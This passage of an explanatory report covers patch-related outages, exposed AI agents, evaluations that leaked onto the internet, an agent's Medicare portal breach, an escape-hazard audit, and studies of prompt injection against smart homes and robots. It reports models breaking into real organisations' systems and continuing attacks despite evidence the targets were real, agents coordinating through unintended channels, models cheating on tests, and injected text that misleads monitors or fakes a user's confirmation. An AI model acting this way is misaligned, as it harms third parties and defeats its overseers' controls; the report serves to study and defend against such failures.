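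Administration officials stressed that the outages were unrelated. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called them "distinct" and "different in their causation" (Tucker and Toropin, 2026, *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told a House committee on 18 November that they were separate outages associated with maintenance and technical changes, not a coordinated attack. But in a television interview the day before, he had said that many organisations were patching old systems and that such things happen when they do.

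These accounts can both be true. Two outages can have different technical causes and still both result from pressure to install patches quickly, just as an icy road can contribute to two car accidents that involve different mistakes. It is harder to determine whether that pressure was present in each case, and a statement that the causes were distinct isn't enough to settle this.

Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin offered another theory on Fox News. Citing an unnamed contact in the technology industry, he said that "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI, was responsible. The contact suggested that programs that write and repair their own code could overwhelm systems unable to keep up with them. In the same interview, Mullin called the incidents unrelated. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University (NYU) and a critic of the AI industry, told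 Lichtenberg that the contact's intuition seemed right and that the companies were probably not being fully candid. Neither Mullin nor Marcus offered technical evidence that such a program had caused any of the six outages.

Some independent experts find the patching explanation plausible. Arun Sundararajan of NYU told ABC News that detection of vulnerabilities had improved dramatically, but fixing them had not sped up as much. Vasant Dhar, also of NYU, was less satisfied. He says in ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) that "no one has fully explained anything" beyond saying that patches have caused outages.

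The evidence linking outages to AI-found flaws is strongest for the NSA and Chase, though it is second-hand in both cases. Warner's office named the NSA and the banks, and The Washington Sun's sources say that the NSA and Wall Street executives gave the same explanation themselves. In public, the NSA has mentioned only scheduled routine maintenance, which may have included security patches, and Chase has mentioned only a software bug. According to Lichtenberg, an FBI official traced the Chase outage to software that the bank had released that Monday, but that release could have contained a security fix, a new feature or both.

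Forlini says that Bank of America and Wells Fargo also had outages that week. Bussewitz and Sweet's reporting suggests that Bank of America's problem was mostly with its Chase transactions, and Lichtenberg describes the delays at Wells Fargo the same way. The problems at these two banks are therefore weak evidence that patches disrupted several banks.

The Microsoft and FAA incidents do not appear to have come from patching flaws found by AI. Microsoft's defect came from an update four months earlier, and the company said the outage was "not related to cyber or AI agents". Nothing published connects the July update to a flaw found by AI. The FAA's contractor was replacing old cables and network equipment to modernise the system, not applying a security patch. Apple has said only that an internal update caused its outage, and United's explanation is too brief to support any conclusion.

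In five of the six cases, somebody had recently changed the system or was working on it. That supports Clayton's general description, but engineers have always caused outages by changing things. To show that AI has made such outages more common, researchers would need to count similar failures in ordinary weeks and know the reason for each change.

### Patch now or test first?

Even if AI-found flaws caused only one or two of these outages, the arithmetic of patching is worth working through. Suppose each patch has a 1% chance of breaking something, and a company installs 100 of them. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is:

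1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

The company has a 63% chance of at least one failure, and should expect one on average. The 1% is an invented figure, and real patches aren't fully independent, since suppliers often bundle many into one update. But at any fixed failure rate, more patches mean more failures. At 1%, 170 patches would cause 1.7 failures on average and 1,400 would cause 14. To average only 1.7 failures from 1,400 patches, engineers would have to reduce the chance of failure to about 0.12% per patch. That would mean testing each patch much more thoroughly, but they have less time for each one. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that teams can't always test every update fully because there are so many.

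The company also has to consider what happens if it waits. Attackers can look up a known flaw and use it against anyone who hasn't installed the patch, and AI helps them do so sooner. In the retailer's table of losses, an afternoon offline cost $5,000 and the theft of customer records cost $200,000. Suppose each failed patch takes the server down for an afternoon, and the retailer can choose between two plans for 100 patches:

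| Plan | Chance that each patch fails | Chance of at least one failure | Expected cost of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install at once | 1% | 63% | $5,000 |
| Test for a week, then install | 0.2% | 18% | $1,000 |

Testing saves $4,000 on average, not counting the cost of the testing itself. That is 2% of the cost of a theft, so the retailer should test first if a week's delay adds less than two percentage points to the chance of a theft, and install at once if it adds more. The original table put the chance of a theft at one in five per year, or about 0.4% per week, so a week with 100 known flaws open would have to raise the risk about sixfold before installing at once became the better choice.

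Whether to test a patch first depends on the cost of an outage. If a failed patch cost $50,000 instead of $5,000, testing would save $40,000, and the retailer should test unless the delay added 20 percentage points to the risk of an attack. An outage would do far more damage in air traffic control than at an online shop, but an attack may also do more damage there. Doing this calculation well requires an estimate of how likely attackers are to use each flaw.

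A company can immediately install the few of the 100 patches that fix flaws strangers could reach from the internet, and test the rest first. It can also install a patch on a few machines first, watch them, and keep a way to undo the change. If it has a backup system, it should leave that system unpatched until the main one has run safely for a while, so that one bad patch doesn't stop both.

These precautions work best for patches that fail quickly. Microsoft's defect caused no trouble until an unusual combination of load and capacity in November, so a careful trial in July could easily have missed it. To find it, engineers would have had to test the patch at peak load with some of the servers switched off.

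Specialists disagree about how long the strain will last. Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY AI, told Forlini that poor implementation caused the outages. The tool finds a flaw in seconds but may not detect what else a fix will break, and the person who approves the fix sees only a recommendation. Steinhauer considers the disruption a necessary phase and compares it to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is inconvenient but better than a collapse. Steinhauer hopes the number of flaws will peak and then fall as companies fix the underlying problems.

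That would happen if old software contained a limited number of flaws and AI was working through them. It might not happen if each new model finds flaws that the last one missed, or if companies use AI to write new software faster than they can check it. Microsoft's increase from about 170 fixes to 1,400 is consistent with either outcome. For now, a company would be prudent to plan for patch volumes to stay high and to budget for testing as well as finding flaws.

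## What does a network connection add to the risk?

A software flaw is most dangerous on a machine that strangers can reach, which is why security teams patch those machines first. If the retailer's AI agent can open websites and send requests, it can also damage companies that have no dealings with the retailer. Where several agents and tools share a network, one agent's mistake can end up in another agent's instructions. A precaution against one of these dangers may not reduce the others. For example, a password that keeps strangers out of the agent's control panel doesn't stop the agent from reaching other companies' systems.

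### Agents that strangers can reach

OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own computers, became popular in January 2026. Owners often connect it to their email, files and messaging accounts, and manage it through a control panel in a web browser. Anyone who can use the panel can use everything the agent can access.

Early versions of OpenClaw were designed on the assumption that only the owner's computer could reach the control panel, so they did not require a password for connections from that computer. Some people ran OpenClaw on a rented server, behind a second program that forwarded visitors' requests. Those requests appeared to come from the server itself, so OpenClaw accepted them without a password. In late January, the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds of panels on the open internet. Some had no working login and exposed private conversations and keys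 to other services.

Censys, a company that scans the internet, counted more than 21,000 reachable OpenClaw installations on 31 January 2026. Many would still have required a password, so the count doesn't show how many a stranger could have taken over.

Owners also let attackers in by installing malicious add-ons. In early February, Koi Security checked the 2,857 add-ons in OpenClaw's public catalogue and found that 341 were malicious, about 12% of those on offer, though not necessarily of those people installed. The same week, the security company Wiz reported that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had left its database open to outsiders. The database held about 1.5 million tokens, and anyone with one of them could have posted as one of the agents.

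Professional developers leave services open too, and other companies' agents may now be among those who use them. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from a sandbox (an isolated environment for running untrusted code) at the cloud company Modal. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that nobody had compromised Modal's platform. One of its customers had left open an address through which anyone on the internet could run code in the customer's sandboxes.

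Classic risk assessment handles this kind of exposure fairly well. The retailer can list its machines, scan them from outside, put a login on each one and treat add-ons as untrusted software. But it would have to rate the impact higher than for an exposed web server, because a stranger could use an exposed agent to send email or issue refunds from the owner's accounts, as well as read stored data.

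### Tests that were accidentally online

Before AI companies release a model, they test how well it can break into computers. In a common test, called capture the flag, the model has to find a secret hidden on another machine in a fictional scenario. Developers often switch off some safeguards to measure the model's full ability. This is safe only if the test network has no connection to outside networks.

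Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests run on networks that were accidentally connected to the internet. Anthropic had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environment. The prompts also didn't specify which systems were off limits. The models searched for the flag on the real internet and broke into the systems of three organisations.

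Other developers had similar incidents. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that one of its models had exploited a real website whose address matched the name of a fictional target. Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had changed a company's internal systems. In September, Anthropic added a fourth case that its first search had missed, and Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026).

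| Model | Consequences outside the test | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | Broke into third parties' systems | Had tried to abandon the task, but the abort command didn't work |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took credentials, reached several hundred rows of live data and deleted records | Continued in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security company's database | Reasoned that it was still in a simulation |
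| Anthropic's internal research model | Broke into one company's application | Stopped |
| Google's Gemini | Entered protected systems at three companies | Stopped |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | Changed a company's internal systems | Not reported |
| An OpenAI model | Exploited a real website and used its credentials | Not reported |

Irregular had supplied the test environment in every case, so four competing developers had all relied on it to keep their models offline. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular notified the developers in late July and regards their breaches as one issue. The breaches were a common-mode failure, which a developer that assessed only its own systems would have missed.

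The breaches also went unnoticed for months. The earliest was in January, and Anthropic began looking on 23 July, after OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had detected the intrusion. Anthropic concedes that checking every route to the internet before the tests and watching the logs during them would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Google learned of its case in late July but judged it didn't require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026).

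### Was the network or the model at fault?

In July, Anthropic said its incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, which is how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. Anthropic had told Claude that the systems it encountered were simulated, and Claude had repeatedly written the same in its reasoning.

Anthropic withdrew that judgement in September after further experiments. When its researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same tool results without the earlier conversation, the copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. The researchers also reran parts of the original test with stronger hints that the internet was real. Mythos 5 acknowledged the possible harm more often but kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning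 and recklessness, meaning a willingness to do harm in narrow pursuit of a task.

The internal research model may have stopped by chance, since it usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran it from points in the same test. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in this test, so their rate on a real network may differ.

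Google doesn't consider Gemini's behaviour misaligned, because the model mistook real companies for authorised targets and stopped when it realised the mistake. Anthropic's reversal is a reason to be cautious about such early judgements, especially those based on the model's own account of what it believed. Still, Anthropic believes isolating the test environments as planned would have prevented all of its incidents, whatever was wrong with the models.

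The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a related problem in a test where it deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools and work more like human attackers. It specified which simulated networks they could attack but not what they were allowed to do on the open internet. AISI identified 19 events in which agents went beyond the test's scope. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another developer's models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in AISI's testing.

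### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a government website while researching medical spending, a task that didn't involve hacking. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and messages that the Australian government released.

On 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, had left a flaw that let visitors without an account run commands on the server. The agent used this flaw to retrieve public and non-public files. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

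The direct damage seems to have been small. OpenAI told the agency that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. In its own review, OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records, personal information or credentials, or had deleted anything.

The delay in telling Services Australia about the breach could have done more harm than the agent did. For 12 weeks after the breach, the agency didn't know that strangers could run commands on its server. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August but didn't write to the agency until 10 September. It wrote to an address for tip-offs from the public, and staff first saw the message a day and a half later.

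A company that gives agents access to the web therefore needs to plan for damage to other people's systems. The retailer's table of losses has no row for such damage. The retailer would need to add one, set up a way to find out quickly what its agents have done, and make someone responsible for telling the victims.

### An audit of 22 incidents

Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, examined 22 published incidents from January 2025 to September 2026 in which agents went beyond what their operators had allowed, or tried to. In 20 of them the environment let the action take effect. The most common weakness was open outbound access, which appeared in 19, sometimes together with an exposed credential or a fictional target that shared its name with a real one.

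These counts don't show how often networks fail to stop agents, because blocked attempts seldom lead to public reports. The two incidents without an outside effect were experiments designed to keep any effect inside a sandbox. Six of the 19 cases of open access come from Irregular's environments and are closer to one fault than to six separate ones. Bouke also says all 19 environments were meant to be isolated, but the one in the UK test was not.

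The audit has a single author and depends on what companies chose to publish. Bouke could read the original reports for 18 incidents and relied on sources that quoted the reports for the other four. Nine reports lack the detail needed to judge whether the agent could have completed its task within the rules. A second coder who read the same reports agreed with the first on that question for only 55% of the incidents.

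The audit's formula is useful even if the counts are uncertain. Bouke calls an out-of-scope action that takes effect an "escape", and the chance of one on a given attempt the escape hazard:

escape hazard = chance of an out-of-scope attempt × chance that the environment lets it succeed

Suppose an agent tries to access something off limits on 10% of its attempts. If the network blocks none of these, the escape hazard is 10%. If it blocks nine out of ten, the hazard is 1%. Training the agent to try a tenth as often, with no blocking, would also reduce the hazard to 1%.

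An agent usually makes many attempts, and a run can also end because the agent finishes the task, gives up or is cut off by a monitor. If the chances stay the same throughout, the chance of an escape within *K* attempts is:

(*e* ÷ *h*) × [1 − (1 − *h*)ᴷ]

Here *e* is the escape hazard and *h* is the chance that the run ends on a given attempt for any reason, including an escape. The first two rows of the table are Bouke's example, and the other three apply the same formula to invented cases.

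| Situation | Finishes properly, per attempt | Stops safely, per attempt | Escapes, per attempt | Escape within 10 attempts | Escape with unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low hazards | 1% | 0 | 1% | 9.2% | 50% |
| High hazards | 10% | 0 | 10% | 44.6% | 50% |
| High hazards, but the network blocks nine in ten escapes | 10% | 0 | 1% | 6.3% | 9.1% |
| Impossible task, agent never stops | 0 | 0 | 10% | 65.1% | 100% |
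| Impossible task, agent sometimes stops | 0 | 10% | 10% | 44.6% | 50% |

In Bouke's example, the agent is as likely to escape as to finish properly whether the hazards are low or high, so with unlimited attempts the chance of escape is 50% in both cases. Within ten attempts, the chance is 9.2% with low hazards and 44.6% with high ones, because most low-hazard runs are still going when the attempts run out. An agent that would often escape if it ran all night could therefore look safe in a test that allows only ten attempts.

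The formula treats each attempt alike, but an agent that is blocked may give up or try harder to get around the block. Bouke therefore doesn't treat the first factor as a fixed property of the model or the second as a fixed property of the network.

Published incidents can't show separately how often a model attempts a prohibited action and how often its attempts succeed, because reports rarely count failed attempts. Experiments can measure both. In one that Bouke cites, a model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and succeeded in 41%, so the environment stopped it in about half of the runs in which it tried. In another, a model attempted them in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in three. A test that recorded only successes would have made the second model look much better behaved, although it tried at least as often.

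### What falls to the developer and the operator

A model's developer has the most influence over how often it tries something off limits and whether it stops when it can't finish a task. The operator controls whether an attempt succeeds by setting network access and permissions and by handling credentials. The operator can also limit the number of attempts and use a monitor to end the run. The retailer is the operator when it uses a model bought from another company. In the capture-the-flag tests, Anthropic was the developer and shared the operator's role with Irregular, and either company could have checked whether the machines were online.

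It matters whether agents stop when a task is impossible. The OpenAI test that led to the attack on Hugging Face included 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on their improvised message board. Bouke calculates that an unsolved task was 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. The ratio doesn't prove that impossibility caused the behaviour, because the unsolved tasks may have been harder and agents discuss hard problems more. But OpenAI names impossible tasks as a cause.

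Agents seem less likely to break rules when they can refer a problem to a person. In the ImpossibleBench experiment, the tests for a programming task contradicted its instructions, so an agent could pass only by cheating. GPT-5 cheated in 54% of cases, but in 9% when it could flag the task for a person instead. The experiment measured cheating on tests, so the effect on attempts to break out of a network may be different.

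An autonomous AI system can stop a task only if its developer has made it willing to stop and its environment gives it a way to do so. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was willing, at least at first, and tried to abort its task, but a misconfiguration made the command fail. It tried to give up seven more times, and later broke into third parties' systems.

### How trouble spreads between connected agents

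Suppose the retailer has one agent that reads suppliers' emails, another that keeps the stock records and a third that places orders. The email agent misreads a message and reports that a supplier has stopped making a certain kettle. The stock agent marks the kettle as discontinued, and the ordering agent buys 500 of a different model. The stock and ordering agents both acted reasonably on the information they received. An employee who checks will find that all three systems agree, although they all depend on the same misreading.

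A hidden instruction can spread the same way. The email agent can't place orders, but if the ordering agent trusts its messages, a stranger who controls the email agent can place one indirectly. This is the confused deputy problem with a second agent involved. An agent's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it has read, but that rule works here only if the message includes a record of who wrote the original text. If the email agent summarises a stranger's request and the software drops that record, the request appears to the ordering agent to come from the email agent itself.

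Agents can also influence one another even when nobody has connected them. Seven of the 22 incidents involved several agents, and each time the agents used a channel that the environment wasn't supposed to provide, such as a package repository or a file-sharing site. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI called the episode an instance of misalignment in a statement reported by Fortune (2026).

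In the Hugging Face incident, about 1,200 agents used the shared channel and about 700 took part in the intrusion. METR investigated independently and concluded that the agents knew the attack was out of scope. A design that relies on some agents to object when others misbehave could therefore fail when many copies of one model work together.

In the UK test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found and used a GitHub token that another company's agent had left publicly accessible. This linked the two agents, although neither company had arranged for them to work together. A risk assessment that covers only planned connections would have missed this link, because each agent's designers could reasonably have assumed that it was working alone.

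Damage also spreads when ordinary programs treat what they receive from other programs as safe. Claude Mythos 5 entered the database of a security company it had not previously encountered. The company ran a scanner that automatically installed new packages to check them for malware. Anthropic believes the scanner treated packages from the public registry as safe to install. The malicious package was online for only about an hour, but it ran on the 15 affected systems without anyone there having to decide to run it.

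An agent's error can spread to the program that is supposed to catch it. Anthropic later tested whether its new monitors would have detected the incidents. One kind, which reads a model's reasoning after the run, missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. A monitor that sees only actions and destinations would be harder to mislead, but it would have less information about why the agent acted.

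Running more agents can raise the risk even when they don't communicate. If ten agents each have a 9.2% chance of escaping and their runs are independent, the chance that at least one escapes is about 62%. That chance could be as low as 9.2% if the agents all tend to fail in the same situations, and it can't exceed 92% however their failures are related. Agents that share what they find could raise one another's chances above 9.2%, and the 92% limit would then no longer apply.

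The retailer can limit the damage by separating agents that don't need to communicate. Twenty agents on one network form 190 pairs that could affect each other directly. Splitting them into four separate groups of five reduces this to 40 pairs, and one compromised agent could then directly affect four others instead of 19. A database or credential that all four groups share would connect them again.

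### What isolation costs

An outbound allow-list names the addresses that a system may contact and blocks everything else. The retailer's customer service agent needs to reach the model provider, the payment service, the courier and little else, so a list would hardly reduce its usefulness. But somebody has to maintain the list. If the courier moves its tracking service to a new address, the agent can't track parcels until an employee adds that address.

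A list of approved sites restricts research much more. An agent investigating medical spending doesn't know in advance which sites hold the figures, and neither does its operator. A short list would miss good sources, while a list of every government website would have included the Medicare portal. The operator could let the agent read only pages that a separate program has already collected, but the information would be older and less complete.

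Coding agents often need to download software packages, but an operator can keep copies of approved ones on an internal server instead of giving the agents internet access. Developers then have to wait when they need a package that isn't on the server. The server must also refuse uploads from agents, because agents in OpenAI's tests used an internal package repository to pass messages to one another.

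Blocking causes another problem when agents don't accept a refusal. Bouke cites a test of coding agents under strict permissions in which the environment blocked an action in 33% of 2,051 trials. Some agents then continued until they ran out of time or produced a wrong solution. The operator may lose less work if the software tells the agent that a block is deliberate and gives it a way to ask for help, but a refusal will still sometimes end a legitimate task.

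Isolation has also failed when developers did set it up. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's models got out of a closed test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. Testers of the most capable models may need a network with no physical link to the internet, which would mean carrying in every tool and update by hand. They would also learn less about how a model behaves online, which is why the UK institute had allowed internet access.

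An allow-list also doesn't prevent harm at an approved address. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes a report of an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the change. Any allow-list would have had to include the booking system for the assistant to do its job. The gym could have prevented this by enforcing its booking rules on the server and letting customers change only their own entries.

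Operators who leave agents connected to the internet have to rely more on monitoring. The UK institute's test started on 25 July, and its security staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July. They contained the activity within about an hour, far sooner than anyone noticed the breaches in Irregular's tests. But the agents had already had internet access for three days, and cutting the connection couldn't undo what they had done to outside services.

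## When does an AI failure cause physical harm?

An AI failure causes physical harm when a model's output reaches something that can move, heat up or release a substance, nothing in between blocks it, and somebody is close enough to be hurt. Damage is hardest to undo when an agent controls a machine, because people can be injured, and restoring a backup doesn't reverse an injury.

### From text to motion

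Suppose the retailer installs a robot arm, controlled by an agent, to unpack returned clothes in its warehouse. The table shows step by step how one mistake in the agent's input could injure a worker's hand.

| Step | What happens | What could interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The agent receives a camera image and the instruction to clear the bench | A check on who may give instructions |
| Model's decision | The model mistakes a worker's gloved hand for a returned glove | A second check of the plan before the arm moves |
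| Command | The model requests a grip at that position | A program that rejects positions outside a permitted area |
| Controller | The controller sets the motors' speed and force | Caps on speed and force |
| Machine | The arm moves | An interlock that cuts the motors' power when someone is within reach |
| People nearby | The gripper closes on the hand | An emergency stop button |

The last three safeguards can be independent of the model, meaning they work the same way whatever it outputs and the agent can't change them. An interlock is a device that keeps a machine from running in a dangerous condition. In the warehouse, the interlock could be a light beam around the arm that cuts the power when a person crosses it.

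A speed cap is effective because the energy of a moving object grows with the square of its speed:

energy = ½ × mass × speed²

If the arm's moving parts weigh 10 kg, they carry 20 joules of kinetic energy at 2 metres per second but about 0.3 joules at 0.25 metres per second. A slow arm can still crush a hand against the bench, so it needs a limit on force as well as speed. An interlock that stops the arm when someone crosses a beam has to stop it before the person gets within reach. If the arm takes half a second to stop and a person walks at 1.6 metres per second, the beam must be at least 0.8 metres outside the arm's reach.

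An AI agent can sometimes change a robot's safety limits, even when those limits appear to be independent of it. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, describe robots whose joint limits and speed caps are in a configuration file that a coding agent can edit. In one of their attacks, a false claim in an email leads the agent to reduce a joint's permitted rotation from 320 degrees to 40. That change only makes the robot less useful, but an agent that can edit the file might also raise a speed cap.

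Limits on a robot's motion also can't detect that the task itself is harmful. In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, Grover (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra control a small robot arm. The control software limited the arm's speed and range of movement, but a robot can put a knife in a toy basket without exceeding either limit. The model refused none of 15 harmful household instructions and completed four. The other 11 attempts failed because the robot handled the objects badly.

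Grover then gave the same model the camera images from the start of each trial and asked whether it would carry out the instruction. The model declined all 15 harmful instructions and agreed to all 15 harmless ones used for comparison. Asking this before the first movement would therefore have prevented the harm in these trials. Grover used recorded images, so the result doesn't show whether the model would recognize a danger that appears halfway through a task.

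A monitor can also check each action as the robot works. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes one that tests written safety conditions before and after every action. After any violation, it rejects all further actions, and the language model controlling the robot can't override it. Such a monitor catches only the dangers its conditions cover.

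### Calendar invitations that operated a smart home

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) showed that a calendar invitation could make Google's Gemini assistant open windows, turn on lights and start a boiler. They demonstrated the attack only on their own accounts.

Researchers hid instructions in the title of a calendar invitation, a technique called indirect prompt injection. When the user asked about upcoming events, Gemini's calendar agent read the title and passed it to the central model that coordinates Gemini's agents. Google had tried to keep the agents apart by letting only the central model start another agent, but that model had now received the injected instructions. When the user later thanked Gemini, the central model called the home agent, which had permission to operate the home's appliances.

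The researchers reported the attacks to Google in February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to respond. In a statement for the paper, Google described the techniques as "theoretical", although the researchers had sent videos of them working. Google said it had added more user confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links, and classifiers that detect injected instructions. Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home* describes such attacks as "exceedingly rare" but difficult to defend against.

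Nassi and colleagues rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical, and estimated that safeguards would reduce the risk to between very low and medium. They adapted a cybersecurity standard for cars, which let them score safety separately from privacy, money and daily operations. They rated an open window as a severe safety problem, because a burglar could climb in, and a running boiler as a moderate one.

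The "very likely" rating describes how easy an attack is, based on factors such as the equipment, skill and preparation it needs. It doesn't estimate how often attacks happen, so it is consistent with Engadget's "exceedingly rare". A calendar invitation can't switch off a boiler's thermostat or pressure valve, and the danger depends mostly on whether those work.

### Tests of robots controlled by language models

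Researchers have also demonstrated failures in robots, mostly without an attacker. The RoboHarm test in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models five dangerous tasks, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner or pouring ammonia and bleach into one cup. The models refused 73% of requests for written instructions, but only 19% of the tasks when they controlled a simulated robot by choosing positions for its grippers. On a real robot with the same controls, six models refused 18% of 612 trials. Three models that controlled the robot by setting its joint angles refused 41% of 252 trials.

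Telling the models what the objects were didn't help. Some of them also recognised an object without considering what would happen to it. Claude Fable 5.1 read both labels in 21 of 22 pouring trials and still tried to pour in 18 of them. The models complied in 174 burner trials and didn't mention pressure, explosion or flammability in any of them, although they named these hazards in text.

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tests requests that sound harmless but are dangerous because of what is around the robot. For example, somebody asks the robot to mix a buffer solution, but the two bottles contain bleach and hydrochloric acid. Across six models, the share of dangerous actions rose from 14% when Alt asked in a chat what a robot should do to 47% when the model controlled a simulated arm. The whole increase came from three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one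 of the three, went from 2% to 80%.

In 73% of the unsafe runs, the model had identified the danger before it acted. DeepSeek noted in its reasoning that the mixture would release chlorine gas, poured anyway, and planned to mention the gas in its final report. Reassurance also led models to comply. When controlling the robot step by step, Claude Fable 5.2 followed the original instruction in only 2 of 220 runs, but it complied in 54 more after the operator insisted.

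Sun and Zhang's benchmark, ArmedAgent, tests coding agents that can read email and files while controlling a robot arm. Three OpenAI models, one of them tested at three levels of reasoning effort, reached an unsafe outcome in 72% to 94% of runs and never refused. Attacks through injected text succeeded in 9 or 10 of 11 tasks (82% to 91%). The benchmark also counts offensive drawings and altered settings as unsafe, and most of the tests were simulations. Sun and Zhang ran five tasks once each on a real arm, and all five had unsafe outcomes.

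One ArmedAgent attack gets around a safeguard in ordinary software, the prompt that requires a user to confirm a program's installation. An injected email gets the robot to press the Enter key. Because the keystroke is real, the computer can't distinguish it from a user's approval.

The results for GPT-6 Astra vary widely from test to test:

| Test | Source of danger | Robot | Result for GPT-6 Astra |
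|---|---|---|---|
| RoboHarm, as reported by Grover | A harmful request | Real | Refused 2 of 100, completed 60% |
| Grover's household tasks | A harmful request | Real | Refused 0 of 15, completed 4 |
| ArmedAgent | The scene, the user or injected text | Mostly simulated | Unsafe in 72% to 94%, depending on reasoning effort |
| SayDo | The scene | Simulated | Unsafe in at most 10% |

RoboHarm, Grover and SayDo all used the same control software, Inspect Robots, so the software alone can't explain the difference in their results. SayDo gives the model ready-made skills such as "pour" and a function for speaking to the operator. In Grover's test, the model could only decline a task by using a command meant for goals it couldn't achieve. Models may refuse more often when they have an obvious way to object, but nobody has tested this separately. Caution can also interfere with harmless tasks.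 GPT-6 Astra left 28% of SayDo's harmless tasks unfinished when it controlled the robot step by step.

Attackers can also put a printed message where a robot's camera will see it. In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) photographed a table with paper notes on it and asked three older models to plan a sorting task, without having a robot carry out the plans. The notes redirected the plan in 27% of trials with GPT-4o, 29% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5% with Qwen3-VL-32B.

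A printed pattern can disrupt a robot even if it contains no words. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), one such pattern reduced a real robot arm's success rate from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another. The arm ran a vision-language-action model, which researchers train specifically to turn images and instructions into movements.

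### Robotaxis that stopped in traffic

Robotaxis have already caused harm, mainly by blocking roads. They are not agents built on language models, but they show what happens when many machines respond to the same failure.

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped and did not move on, including some in the middle of intersections, where other drivers had to swerve around them. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the gridlock mainly to the size of the outage and the number of dark signals.

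Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but occasionally request a confirmation check before proceeding. After a major power failure, the company said its cars had handled 7,000 dark signals successfully and promised a software update, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). The blackout was a common-mode failure, because it made the cars more likely to need help and also disrupted the mobile networks they needed to ask for it. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that cars could lose contact with remote staff, and that hundreds of stalled robotaxis could block roads during an earthquake or a fire.

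A similar stoppage occurred in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026. At least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis reportedly stopped in live traffic, some of them on elevated roads, according to the AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu. Police said no injuries had been reported. The Korean newspaper Electronic Times (2026) reports rear-end collisions and faulty emergency-call functions in some cars.

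The only detailed explanation comes from a commentary on the Chinese news site ifeng (2026), which puts the number of cars at 80 to 100. According to the commentary, the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, and this triggered a "minimum risk strategy" that stopped them where they were. One passenger was stuck on an elevated road for almost two hours and couldn't get effective help through the SOS button or the phone in the back seat. The commentary isn't an official investigation, so the cause is less certain than the fact that the cars stopped. A draft Chinese standard completed in June would require self-driving cars to handle such situations with their onboard systems when the connection or remote assistance fails.

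### Why stopping isn't always safe

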